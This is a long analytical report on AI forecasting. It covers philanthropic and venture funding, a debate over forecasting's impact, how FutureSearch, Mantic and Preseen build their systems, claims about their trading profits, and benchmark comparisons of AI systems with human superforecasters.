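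Some other funding remains. In March, a Coefficient Giving call for courses, fellowships, workshops and similar programs still included forecasting and "AI for epistemics", according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research center at the University of Washington. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that lists forecasting as a supporting field. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds emerging technologies, has asked for proposals for automated forecasting systems, particularly ones that predict technological change.

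### Has forecasting earned its funding?

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, thinks charities should stop treating forecasting as a major area for donations. He estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, have spent close to $100 million on it. If he is right, the five AI grants make up about 2% of that total. Most of his evidence concerns human forecasting.

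His main objection is that forecasters start with a method and look for a problem to use it on, whereas he would start with a problem and ask which methods help. He contrasts forecasting with charities whose results are visible, such as those that have gotten hens out of cages or distributed malaria nets. He accepts that donors should sometimes make grants that will probably fail, but only if they stop when the large benefit they hoped for doesn't come. After this much money and, by his estimate, thousands of person-years of work, he thinks someone should be able to point to decisions that forecasting has clearly improved.

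He also says that most of the money has gone to platforms and software. If forecasts were very useful, he would expect donors to hire teams of forecasters or subsidize prediction markets on important questions instead. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding partly because people in the movement enjoy it: it is like a game, and players can feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a market from 57% to 53%.

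This test is partly unfair to research organizations, which often build tools before many people use them, but donors can't defer it forever. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals made it fairly easy to defer. Evidence that decision-makers wanted a project counted in its favor, but the funder named this as one of the criteria a successful proposal was least likely to need.

Rosenberg replied to Abramovitch and acknowledged that his job gave him an interest in the answer. He said the Forecasting Research Institute's work had influenced AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable. He also said the institute had advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. He couldn't publish most of the details because the work was confidential, but he said senior national security officials had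 taken an interest in ForecastBench after it showed that AI could match top human forecasters in about another year if the trend continued.

His best public example is a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters debated the chances of various catastrophes. The participants predicted that AI models would soon reach the maximum score on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy later issued a call for better benchmarks, and told the institute that the tournament had helped inspire it.

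In this case a forecast affected a real decision, but the decision-maker was the institute's main funder, which had also given it a $75,000 prize for its report on the tournament. A government or company with no existing interest in forecasting might not respond the same way.

A commenter raised a different problem, that influential forecasts can do harm if they are wrong. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter thought this was far too low and that advice based on such views could have made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly been about AI risks in biology and cybersecurity, where superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. Their agreement makes the advice easier to defend, but both groups could still be wrong.

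Rosenberg conceded that experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress less accurately than he had hoped, often underestimating it, and that he had "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether forecasting research would have enough impact in the future. But he thought Abramovitch was comparing it with the wrong things. He argued that its benefits, like those of a think tank or a public statistics project, are spread widely and hard to count. Governments and charities spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so he considered it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations are reliable.

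Much of his optimism rests on automation. He expects that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Policy researchers could then ask a system their own questions and give it confidential documents to work from. An AI forecaster could also answer thousands of conditional questions that would bore human forecasters, such as how much each of several safeguards would reduce a risk. Prediction markets handle conditional questions badly, but Rosenberg says these are often the questions decision-makers find most helpful.

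Another commenter noticed how much of this reply depended on AI, and argued that AI-related forecasting should compete with the rest of AI safety for funding. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Now that the Forecasting Fund has ended, it largely does.

A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested a way to estimate the benefit to a large organization. The estimate would use the share of the budget that goes through teams that use forecasts, and how much the forecasts change what those teams do. For example, if an agency spends $1 billion a year, teams that use forecasts control 5% of it, and the forecasts lead them to move a tenth of that money to better uses, the forecasts would affect $5 million a year. The benefit would be the extra value from the better uses. Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage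 by a large number. The researcher answered that someone could track these shares, unlike guesses about a small chance of success.

Abramovitch's view of the past fits the public evidence better than Rosenberg's. Rosenberg shows that important people read and cite forecasts, but there is much less evidence that their decisions improved. He says the institute has shown its confidential cases to its funders, so Coefficient Giving may know more than outsiders do. It closed the fund but kept making what it calls key grants, which is consistent with either man's view.

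### Private investors

Investors have meanwhile put money into companies that sell AI forecasts, and the rounds have grown quickly.

| Date | Company | Round | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Mantic | $4 million | Episode 1 |
| December 2025 | Cassi | £500,000 | Twin Track Ventures |
| July 2026 | Preseen | Amount not given | South Park Commons |
| September 2026 | Mantic | $25 million | Radical Ventures |

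Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that Mantic's first round also included the trading firm DRW and several individuals. According to CNA, the backers of its second round include Microsoft's venture fund and Thinking Machines Lab, another AI startup. That round alone is two and a half times the maximum Coefficient Giving had planned to spend on its whole call. Coefficient Giving considered its own funding too small to speed up AI by much, but that reasoning doesn't apply to what investors now spend.

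Cassi, a smaller company, combines AI with human judgment to advise company boards and military commanders. Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised Cassi on its funding, repeats an early claim that Cassi's forecasts outperform unaided human judgment by 50%. That figure means little unless we know which questions were asked and how the forecasts were scored.

Investors expect finance to provide many of the early customers. Aaron Rosenberg, a partner at Radical Ventures who joined Mantic's board, told CNA that hedge funds and trading firms were especially eager because they could profit from better forecasts immediately. Companies and government agencies had also shown interest, and some were already using Mantic's system, but Mantic wouldn't name them. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Preseen, a two-person company whose first funding round Agarwal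 led, was running trials with some of the world's largest hedge funds, a financial data company and an asset manager.

Hedge funds seem willing to pay for forecasts themselves, which answers one of Abramovitch's complaints. But a fund can profit from an election forecast without anyone governing better as a result. Its willingness to pay is evidence that the forecasts may be accurate, but not much evidence that they would help officials avoid a mistake with AI.

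### What charitable money can still add

Mantic is the best test of whether early grants mattered. It received a $610,000 grant almost a year before it announced any private funding, and the grant was equal to about 15% of its first round. That could have let the company do research before it had customers or a public record. But Shevlane had worked at one of the leading AI companies, and Day had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge, so investors might well have funded them anyway. If so, the grant brought Mantic's work forward by months at most, though even that could matter to people who want AI forecasting to arrive early.

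The grants for measurement are easier to justify. A public benchmark helps every developer, including competitors, so no single company has much reason to pay for one. Investors also need results that a company can't choose for itself. Agarwal bases much of his case for Preseen on Metaculus tournaments, and stresses that other people keep the scores. He reports that Preseen's bot finished first of 164 in a tournament for bots and third of 1,283 in one that included people. Charitable money had helped Metaculus start the bot tournaments and maintain its platform. That money therefore also helped investors choose which companies to back, though this was probably not its main purpose.

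Charities can also pay for forecasts that nobody has a financial reason to buy. A trading firm wants a forecast before its competitors have it, and the forecast loses much of its value once everyone knows it. Public debate about AI, however, requires forecasts that everyone can read and criticize. Many important questions also take years to resolve, or are about what would happen under a policy that no government has adopted. A startup serving hedge funds may sometimes answer such questions, but it is unlikely to design its products around them.

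Abramovitch argued that charities had paid for forecasting platforms that the market would have funded anyway. The same objection now applies to a grant that makes a commercial forecaster slightly more accurate. It applies much less to public tests, free question sets, or help for a government department that can't turn its policy problem into questions with clear answers. Coefficient Giving's call included all of these, but ended up competing for money within a fund that was closing.

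## How do the forecasting organizations build their systems, and who uses them?

FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen all add their own software to language models from other companies, and their customers so far are mainly traders.

### FutureSearch

Dan Schwarz worked on forecasting at the self-driving car company Waymo, at Google, where he built an internal prediction market, and at Metaculus, where he was chief technology officer. He started FutureSearch in 2023. In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he said he wants to slow AI development and is racing to make AI forecasts useful before people face the most important decisions about AI.

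FutureSearch's early systems made bad forecasts mainly because they got facts about the present wrong. Any expert could see errors in the model's account of the current situation in Ukraine, for example, and clever reasoning could not make up for them. The company therefore concentrated on web research. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research and reasoning about things that people can already check. The remaining step is turning good information into a good probability, and he keeps most of how that is done secret.

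FutureSearch has published one version of its method, a program that looks for mispriced contracts on the prediction market Kalshi. These contracts pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. The program starts with about 3,500 events and keeps the most heavily traded. A language model then removes questions that insiders may be able to answer, such as who wins a reality show that has finished filming. It also removes questions about sports and cryptocurrency, where specialist traders have better data.

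For each remaining question, six research agents look up the current situation, how often similar events have happened, the main factors, other people's forecasts, and the strongest cases for Yes and for No. Google's Gemini makes one forecast from this research and Anthropic's Claude Opus makes two, independently. The final answer is the median of the three, and the whole process costs about 60 cents.

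In February 2026, FutureSearch used the program to forecast whether the AI company xAI would have a top-ranked model at some point that year. The program's forecast was 78%, while the market price was 50%. Opus relied heavily on reports that xAI had already held first place in January, but gave only about a 60% chance that this counted under Kalshi's rules. If it did count, the answer was already Yes, so the 78% forecast implies only about a 45% chance of Yes if it didn't. Much of the gap between the forecast and the market price therefore came from how to interpret the rules and what had already happened.

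### One forecast from start to finish

For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked the company's commercial system whether US colds and similar infections would halve by 2040, because some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. After two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are separate runs of a model with narrower tasks. At that point it was researching whether large numbers of homes could adopt a particular standard of air cleaning by 2040. Three minutes later it answered 7%.

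The explanation was that several difficult things all had to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines has failed. The project expected to need at least five to seven years to bring a product to market, which left little time for large trials, approval and mass use. People might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness, and air-cleaning equipment is expensive to install in existing buildings. If there were three independent requirements, each with a 40% chance of being met, all three would be met only about 6% of the time.

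According to the system, the United States also doesn't routinely count colds across the whole population, so a real fall might be impossible to prove. The lack of a count affects how the question would resolve more than whether people would be healthier, and the 7% estimate combines the two.

Preseen's system gave 8.8% on the same question, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she interpreted the ambiguous wording. This agreement makes a large error less likely, but all three forecasts could share a wrong assumption. FutureSearch's explanation included only a passing mention that powerful AI might speed up medical progress. Schwarz himself expects something like superintelligence around 2031, nine years before the deadline.

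### Mantic

Mantic, Toby Shevlane and Ben Day's company, hopes that cheap automated forecasts will improve decisions in business and government. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes the company's system, which has a research phase and a prediction phase. For the question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", research agents would look for troop movements in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and news of the Venezuelan economy. A second model then makes the prediction from a summary of the research.

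For questions with a deadline, the second model has to say when the event might happen. It describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each one a weight, and chooses a curve showing when the event would be likely in that scenario. The weighted curves together form a mixture model. The probability that the event happens by a deadline T is

P(T) = Σ wₖ Fₖ(T),

where wₖ is the weight of scenario k and Fₖ(T) is the chance, in that scenario, that the event happens by T. Suppose the model gives a 30% weight to a rapidly worsening crisis, with an 80% chance of an attack before the deadline, and a 70% weight to a long standoff, with a 10% chance. The forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

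A language model that answers two separate questions might give an event a lower chance of happening by June than by May, which is impossible. This method avoids that mistake by producing a single curve, from which the user can read off the chance for any date.

Mantic builds the research software and the tools for making these curves, and it supplies data that general models can't easily get. In tournaments up to fall 2025, it used unmodified models from other companies. It has since further trained an open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for the prediction phase. Shevlane told AFP that the most advanced systems can also write their own questions (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, The Straits Times, 2026). This could help customers who know what worries them but not how to turn it into a question that will resolve.

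### Preseen

Theo Summer built a forecasting tool in 2022 and abandoned it because the model made too many mathematical errors. He tried again in 2025 with better models, won a Metaculus tournament for bots, and left his software job. His co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, had left a PhD on language models at Princeton and, according to Y Combinator, co-founded a startup that sold people's unwanted belongings for them. They want to forecast world events for investors and other large institutions.

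Most of what is public about Preseen's methods comes from Agarwal, its lead investor. A customer enters a question with a deadline, and the system returns a probability about fifteen minutes later and keeps updating it. Separate agents study primary records, and the software then reconciles their estimates. Veselovsky spent months building programs to collect government data, satellite images and procurement records. The programs also track diplomatic flights and enrollment at international schools, which might fall if foreign families expected trouble.

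Agarwal says these programs detected unusual Russian flights in December 2025 before anyone had published anything about them, but he gives no example of a forecast that improved as a result.

The newsletter Telling the Future, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, has more ordinary examples. For one tournament question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster says a language model can do in half an hour what would take them a week. The agents still have trouble with some web pages that people can read easily, and are sometimes overconfident or make mistakes with probabilities.

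### Why these techniques should help

Developers can combine models from several companies, buy data, score pundits and rerun old questions without changing the underlying model.

Combining models works when their errors differ. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

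Averaging five forecasts removes only 8% of the variance if the correlation between them is 0.9, but 56% if it is 0.3. Averaging many runs of one model mostly removes random variation between its answers, while a different company's model may also make different systematic errors.

Mantic's best combination used five forecasts, two from its own trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Mantic found that Gemini and GPT-5 made similar predictions, so combining them added little. Grok was accurate but its predictions differed more from theirs, and removing it worsened the combination's score most. Mantic seems to have chosen the combination using the same questions it was scored on, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new ones.

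FutureSearch's published program has less variety, because two of its three forecasts come from Opus. On the xAI question, the Opus forecasts were 78% and 82%, and the Gemini forecast was 62%. The median would have been between 78% and 82% regardless of the Gemini forecast.

More forecasts also don't help if they share a mistaken premise. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026, Schwarz used FutureSearch to build a model of the situation out of 33 smaller forecasts. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time. FutureSearch is now working on linking forecasts so that each new one can draw on earlier ones. Schwarz says early results are encouraging, but the links could also spread an error.

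Paywalled data should help when it contains something that other forecasters don't know. Such data is especially useful in trading, since the market price already reflects most public news. Alur and colleagues found that better searching led to better forecasts. In a live test, their system's Brier score was 3.6 times worse without search, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. The review also describes a survey of 39 bot makers in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, in which bots with more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). However, people who add sources may also be more careful in other ways, and the survey doesn't isolate the value of paid data.

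Preseen is also trying to score news pundits on their past predictions and use the scores to decide whom to include, the Hindustan Times reports. Journalists often quote people because they are prominent, so a model that reads the news will take in the same people's views. A record of who has been right would let it give more weight to better sources. But pundits rarely make precise predictions, and a small sample is weak evidence of skill. Someone who got 14 out of 20 predictions right has a 70% success rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so they may be no better than someone with a true rate of 60%.

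Developers use pastcasting to check whether a change to their system helps. FutureSearch gives a model a snapshot of the internet saved some months ago, choosing a model whose training data ended before the events in question. Developers can change an instruction or a data source, run the same questions again, and compare the scores. FutureSearch used its benchmark, Bench to the Future, to score Claude Fable within 24 hours of the model's release.

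Asking a model to pretend that it doesn't know what happened is a poor way to hide the answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which this approach left a 52% gap in Brier scores. Developers can also tune a system to the wrong target. Metaculus optimized a prompt to bring one model's forecasts closer to those of the human crowd. The new prompt beat the original by that measure, but on more than 350 live questions it earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

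It is unclear how much of an advantage the companies' private methods give them. Jeffrey Liang, an independent developer in Texas, won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, with a system he says took him less than 150 hours and about $2,000. In the fall 2025 survey, development time barely correlated with a bot's score. Reliability matters a lot. The developer of one leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error, and about 150 more by missing ten questions.

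### The organizations that keep score

Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute both measure AI forecasters, but Metaculus also helps people build them. It provides a basic bot that a beginner can set up in under an hour, gives prizes, surveys the developers and publishes what seems to have worked. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, interviewing Metaculus's Deger Turan in *Scaling Superforecasting*, described its bot tournament as a way to advance AI forecasting. Many developers use Metaculus's fast-resolving questions to test changes to their bots, because answers that nobody knows yet can't leak.

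The institute's main contribution is comparing AI systems with human superforecasters. It says in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that its benchmark is the only one that does this. Epoch AI notes that models can't have seen the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet.

Buyers can use both organizations' results to check a startup's general claims, but not to find out how well a system will work on their own problems. *AI Forecasting in 2026* found no published test of forecasting systems on an organization's internal questions using its private documents. A system that predicts elections well might do poorly at predicting whether a company's new product will be ready by March.

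### Who buys the forecasts

Veselovsky agrees that hedge funds are the quickest to buy, and Shevlane told AFP that some of Mantic's customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also gives an unnamed large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and it has worked for the British government.

FutureSearch sells to anyone with a credit card. Schwarz says a forecast usually costs a dollar or two, although Alexander's cost $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. The case studies listed alongside FutureSearch's *Find Profitable Prediction Market Trades* include forecasts of how a project would do at three levels of grant funding and which new chief executive would most raise a company's share price. These are closer to real decisions than most tournament questions because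 they compare the results of different choices.

### Claims about trading profits

Summer reportedly turned $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal, who has invested in Summer's company, repeats the claim, as does AFP. The Hindustan Times puts the figure at $1.94 million and says it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Alexander heard the story from the founder and believes it.

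That is a gain of about 55,000 times, which luck alone would rarely produce. If prices are fair, a trader's chance of multiplying their money by M is at most 1/M, whatever strategy they use. If a million unskilled traders all tried for a return like Summer's, we would expect at most about 18 to get it. Skill is the more likely explanation, because few traders take such risks and Summer's bot had also won a tournament. Luck is still possible, because millions of people use prediction markets and the public hears about the biggest winners.

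It is harder to know whether the skill was in forecasting. Schwarz says most AI systems that make money on Polymarket, another prediction market, do so by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, exploiting differences between prices, or reacting quickly to news. Alexander suggests that AI can also search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that a person wouldn't have time to look for. These opportunities run out, and when Alexander asked Summer whether the gain could be repeated over the next seven months, Summer said no.

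FutureSearch's claims are smaller and easier to examine. In February 2026, it set up a simulated $100,000 portfolio, described in *From Forecasts to a Portfolio*. From 153 forecasts, it chose 24 positions where it disagreed with the market. The simulation used real offers from other traders, and there were only enough to place about half the money. Its largest disagreement, over the number of SpaceX launches that month, was 39 percentage points, but the available offers limited the bet to $60.

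Four of FutureSearch's positions, worth about 31% of the money it placed, were on the US Senate race in Texas and depended mainly on which of two Democrats won the nomination. That primary could therefore have decided whether the portfolio looked good, although FutureSearch said the variety of subjects meant its results wouldn't depend on getting one area right.

FutureSearch later began placing bets, and by early September its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio had grown by 6% since June, according to the Hindustan Times. At that rate it would grow by roughly 25% a year, a little below the 30% FutureSearch had said would be remarkable. Schwarz warns that the company's results vary wildly because it has made too few trades.

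The company also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%. It published a set of stock rankings in August 2025, and Schwarz said ten months later that the portfolio looked extremely good. But FutureSearch's *Forecasting Stock Revenue and Margins 5-10 Years Out* explains that each valuation depends on forecasts of revenue, profit margins and payments to shareholders five and ten years ahead, none of which can resolve within ten months. Other investors may have come to agree with FutureSearch, or it may have been lucky in its choice of stocks. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the stock tool.

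Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. A hedge fund has strong reason to hide a profitable forecaster and little reason to announce one that lost money. A startup looking for customers will naturally talk about its successes.

### Are these the right customers?

The philanthropic case for AI forecasters was that they could help officials and AI companies avoid disastrous mistakes, but most of the known customers want to make better trades or manage business risks. Mantic's work for the British government comes closer to the philanthropic aim, though officials could use a forecaster for many purposes unrelated to AI. The American company might use its forecasts to comply with a new law or to lobby against it.

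AI companies may be more relevant. Schwarz says OpenAI hired human superforecasters to help evaluate the release of GPT-4, and DeepMind did the same for Gemini. He has signed confidentiality agreements with several leading AI companies, so he can't describe their current interest in detail, but he thinks they are paying much more attention to forecasting. They might use it to release models more safely. He also imagines Anthropic asking a forecaster which letter or concession would persuade an official to lift restrictions on its model. The answer would be valuable to Anthropic even if lifting the restrictions was unwise.

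Even willing users often don't know what to ask. Schwarz showed his first forecaster to dozens of people, including managers, and was shocked that they couldn't think of questions, although they spent all day making decisions that depended on guesses about the future. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone decision-makers pay to think about the future, argues that faster and more accurate forecasts alone won't be useful to decision-makers. The Preseen forecaster agrees that a single probability is hard to use, but thinks AI's detailed answers to follow-up questions could make forecasting useful to everyone.

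Schwarz once predicted that large, visible prediction markets would make governments wiser, and says he was wrong. He now hopes that people will pick up better judgment by talking to chatbots that forecast well, but he expects AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) to arrive before that happens.

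## Do specialized forecasters stay ahead of general models?

Schwarz's hope can come true only if ordinary chatbots catch up with systems like his. Specialized forecasters still seem to lead general models, probably by six months to a year. Most of the evidence comes from three public contests (ForecastBench, Metaculus's FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup), which choose questions and score entrants in quite different ways.

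### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which use figures from sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. Developers can enter any kind of system on the main leaderboard, including one that searches the web or combines several models, and its score appears after 50 days.

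Entrants answer different questions depending on when they join, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price. Suppose the market price implies a 70% chance, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The overall score gives market and non-market questions equal weight.

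In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The figures were 15% and 16% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched them on dataset questions in May.

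A test that finds no clear difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, especially when the human sample is small. Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. They all made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved, along with 521 dataset questions. On market questions, the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173 (95% confidence interval −0.0354 to −0.0016) and Cassi's is −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055). Each interval is about seven times as wide as the gap between the two scores.

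Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with human scores from a single exercise two years earlier. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute itself says its statistical comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had complained that the benchmark was biased in favor of people, because it compares a single model with the median of a group.

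The prompt for each market question also gives entrants a market price, which is ten days old when forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw such prices too. The institute ran its own test models with and without the price, and Dominus puts their typical score on the Brier Index at 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. A coin flip scores 50, so a general model with neither news nor a market price does barely better than chance on these questions.

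Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were clearly less accurate than the market, and none were clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market. Dominus defends leaving it out for these two because other people had already singled them out. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi because it had scored well on much of the same data, so some of its advantage may be luck.

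### FutureEval

Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February as a new name and home for its work on AI forecasting. It includes a leaderboard of general models that all get the same prompt, the bot tournaments, and comparisons with human forecasters.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions between January and April 2026. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. A little over half the questions were yes-or-no, and most of the rest were numeric. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed each one after 90 minutes, so the bots had to work without supervision and couldn't revise their forecasts as events developed.

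The team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer and combined their forecasts, usually by taking the median. Using separate questions kept Metaculus from choosing bots that had merely been lucky against the Pros.

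On a yes-or-no question, the score for the bot team is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability the Pros gave to it. If the Pros gave it 75% and the bots 60%, the bots score −22. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged −20, so differences of that size were typical. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, which is like giving 74% when the Pros give 75%. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could really have been the better one.

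*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the following season, again far from statistically significant. The improvement since spring could also easily be due to chance. Individual Pros did lose ground, however, as nine of the ten ranked above every bot in spring and only four did in summer.

The spring Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, which brought the averages close together. The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions and worse on the other kinds, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

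### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs three four-month Cups a year, with an average of four new questions a week. Anyone can enter. Entrants can change their forecasts while a question is open and are scored on their average accuracy over that time. Bots compete on the same questions as people but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer Cup, which ended in September 2026. Jeffrey Liang's bot won, and the fifth-placed system was apparently FutureSearch's. No AI had won a Cup before, and forecasters on Metaculus had given a 15% chance that a bot would win this one. In the spring Cup, Preseen's bot came third, behind two people.

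The win shows that a bot can outscore hundreds of people over four months on subjects as different as oil prices, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on data centers. It doesn't show that Liang's bot is the best forecaster, or even the best bot, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and several of them may depend on the same event. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one of Preseen's bots finished in the top ten in spring but had dropped to 40th partway through the summer. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again by then.

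The best human forecasters may not have entered, since the prize money was just $5,000. Those who did enter had to fit forecasting around jobs and sleep, while a bot can check every open question several times a day. That helps anyone buying forecasts, but it means that a Cup measures diligence as well as judgment. Telling the Future, whose writer works with Preseen, compared results like these to exhibition matches. Liang's bot was also leading Metaculus's separate tournament for bots when it won, which is some further evidence in its favor.

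General models have done much worse in the Cup. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Metaculus's standard prompt came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026. Most entrants answered few questions, though. The bot also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, so it lost to most of the regular entrants.

### How far behind are general models?

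In July 2026, Scott Alexander estimated that general models were 9 to 12 months behind the best specialized ones. In a November post on Astral Codex Ten, he lowered his estimate to about six months and said he expected general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. He didn't explain how he got either number for the gap.

In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain bot, which had only the standard prompt and a news summary, by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolded bots were roughly 5.6 to 12 months ahead. Metaculus's own summary puts the lead at nine months, and both of Alexander's estimates are consistent with the range.

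The table shows how plain bots have done in each tournament, and how the team of top bots did against the Pros.

| Season | Best plain bot's place | Bot team's score against Pros (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 4th | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 6th | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1.0) |
| First quarter 2025 | 1st | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| Second quarter 2025 | 2nd of 96 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) |
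| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | No comparison |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | −1.3 (−4.9 to 2.4) |

Plain bots were among the best until mid-2025, when scaffolded bots overtook them. Metaculus thinks newer models have become better at using scaffolds, which goes against the idea that general progress steadily makes scaffolds useless. However, the plain bots' relative position didn't worsen between fall and spring. It went from 14th of 134 to 18th of 173, both just outside the top 10%.

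Part of the gap comes from the age of the models. Metaculus keeps its bots unchanged during a season, but other developers can switch to a new model whenever one is released. Its best plain bot in spring ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-scoring outside developers who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4. A plain bot with GPT-5.4 might have placed higher, although the plain GPT-5.2 bot scored slightly below the older GPT-5.1 bot.

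The ForecastBench results seem to suggest that general models lag specialized forecasters by only a short time, since xAI and Google DeepMind, which build general models, weren't far behind Cassi. But the rules allow them to add searches and other forecasting tools, so their entries may also be specialized.

Metaculus's projection suggests a longer lag, of more than a year. It extended a straight line through the scores of plain models and estimated that they would pass the Pros around June 2027, while the team of specialized bots was already about level with the Pros in spring 2026. This comparison is a little unfair to the plain models, because it sets a single model against a team of ten bots. Straight-line projections have also given dates that were somewhat too late. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in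 November 2026, but it announced probable parity four months before that date.

A lag of six months is therefore plausible, but at the low end of what Metaculus has measured. The lag also depends on what counts as a general model. A chatbot that answers from memory is far behind, while one that searches the news and reasons at length may be close.

A forecasting company with a six-month lead over general models can keep that lead for longer than six months. Suppose its scaffold adds 8 points to any model, and models improve by 0.9 points a month. If the company never updates its system, general models will overtake it in about nine months. If it installs each new model as it comes out, it will stay 8 points ahead for as long as the scaffold keeps adding 8 points. Most of its progress will then come from other companies' models, but customers will still get better forecasts from it than from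 the general models alone.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the randomness of events limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that trained people are already close to the limit on questions such as elections. If they are right, the best specialized systems will soon stop improving and general models will catch up. Alexander disagrees but says he has never found a decisive answer to their argument. He expects the results of the next year or two to settle the matter.

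### Will the advantage last?

Finnveden worried in 2024 that much of the work on AI forecasting wouldn't matter after a couple of years. In his Forethought essay, he suggested asking of any project whether more computing power will solve the problem anyway, and whether industry will do the work better because it has more money and its own reasons to do it.

The question about computing power comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Methods that build in human knowledge about a task tend to be overtaken by more general methods that use more computation. A scaffold with fixed steps, such as "first find out how often this kind of event happens", builds in such knowledge. Finnveden expected later forecasters to decide for themselves when to take these steps.

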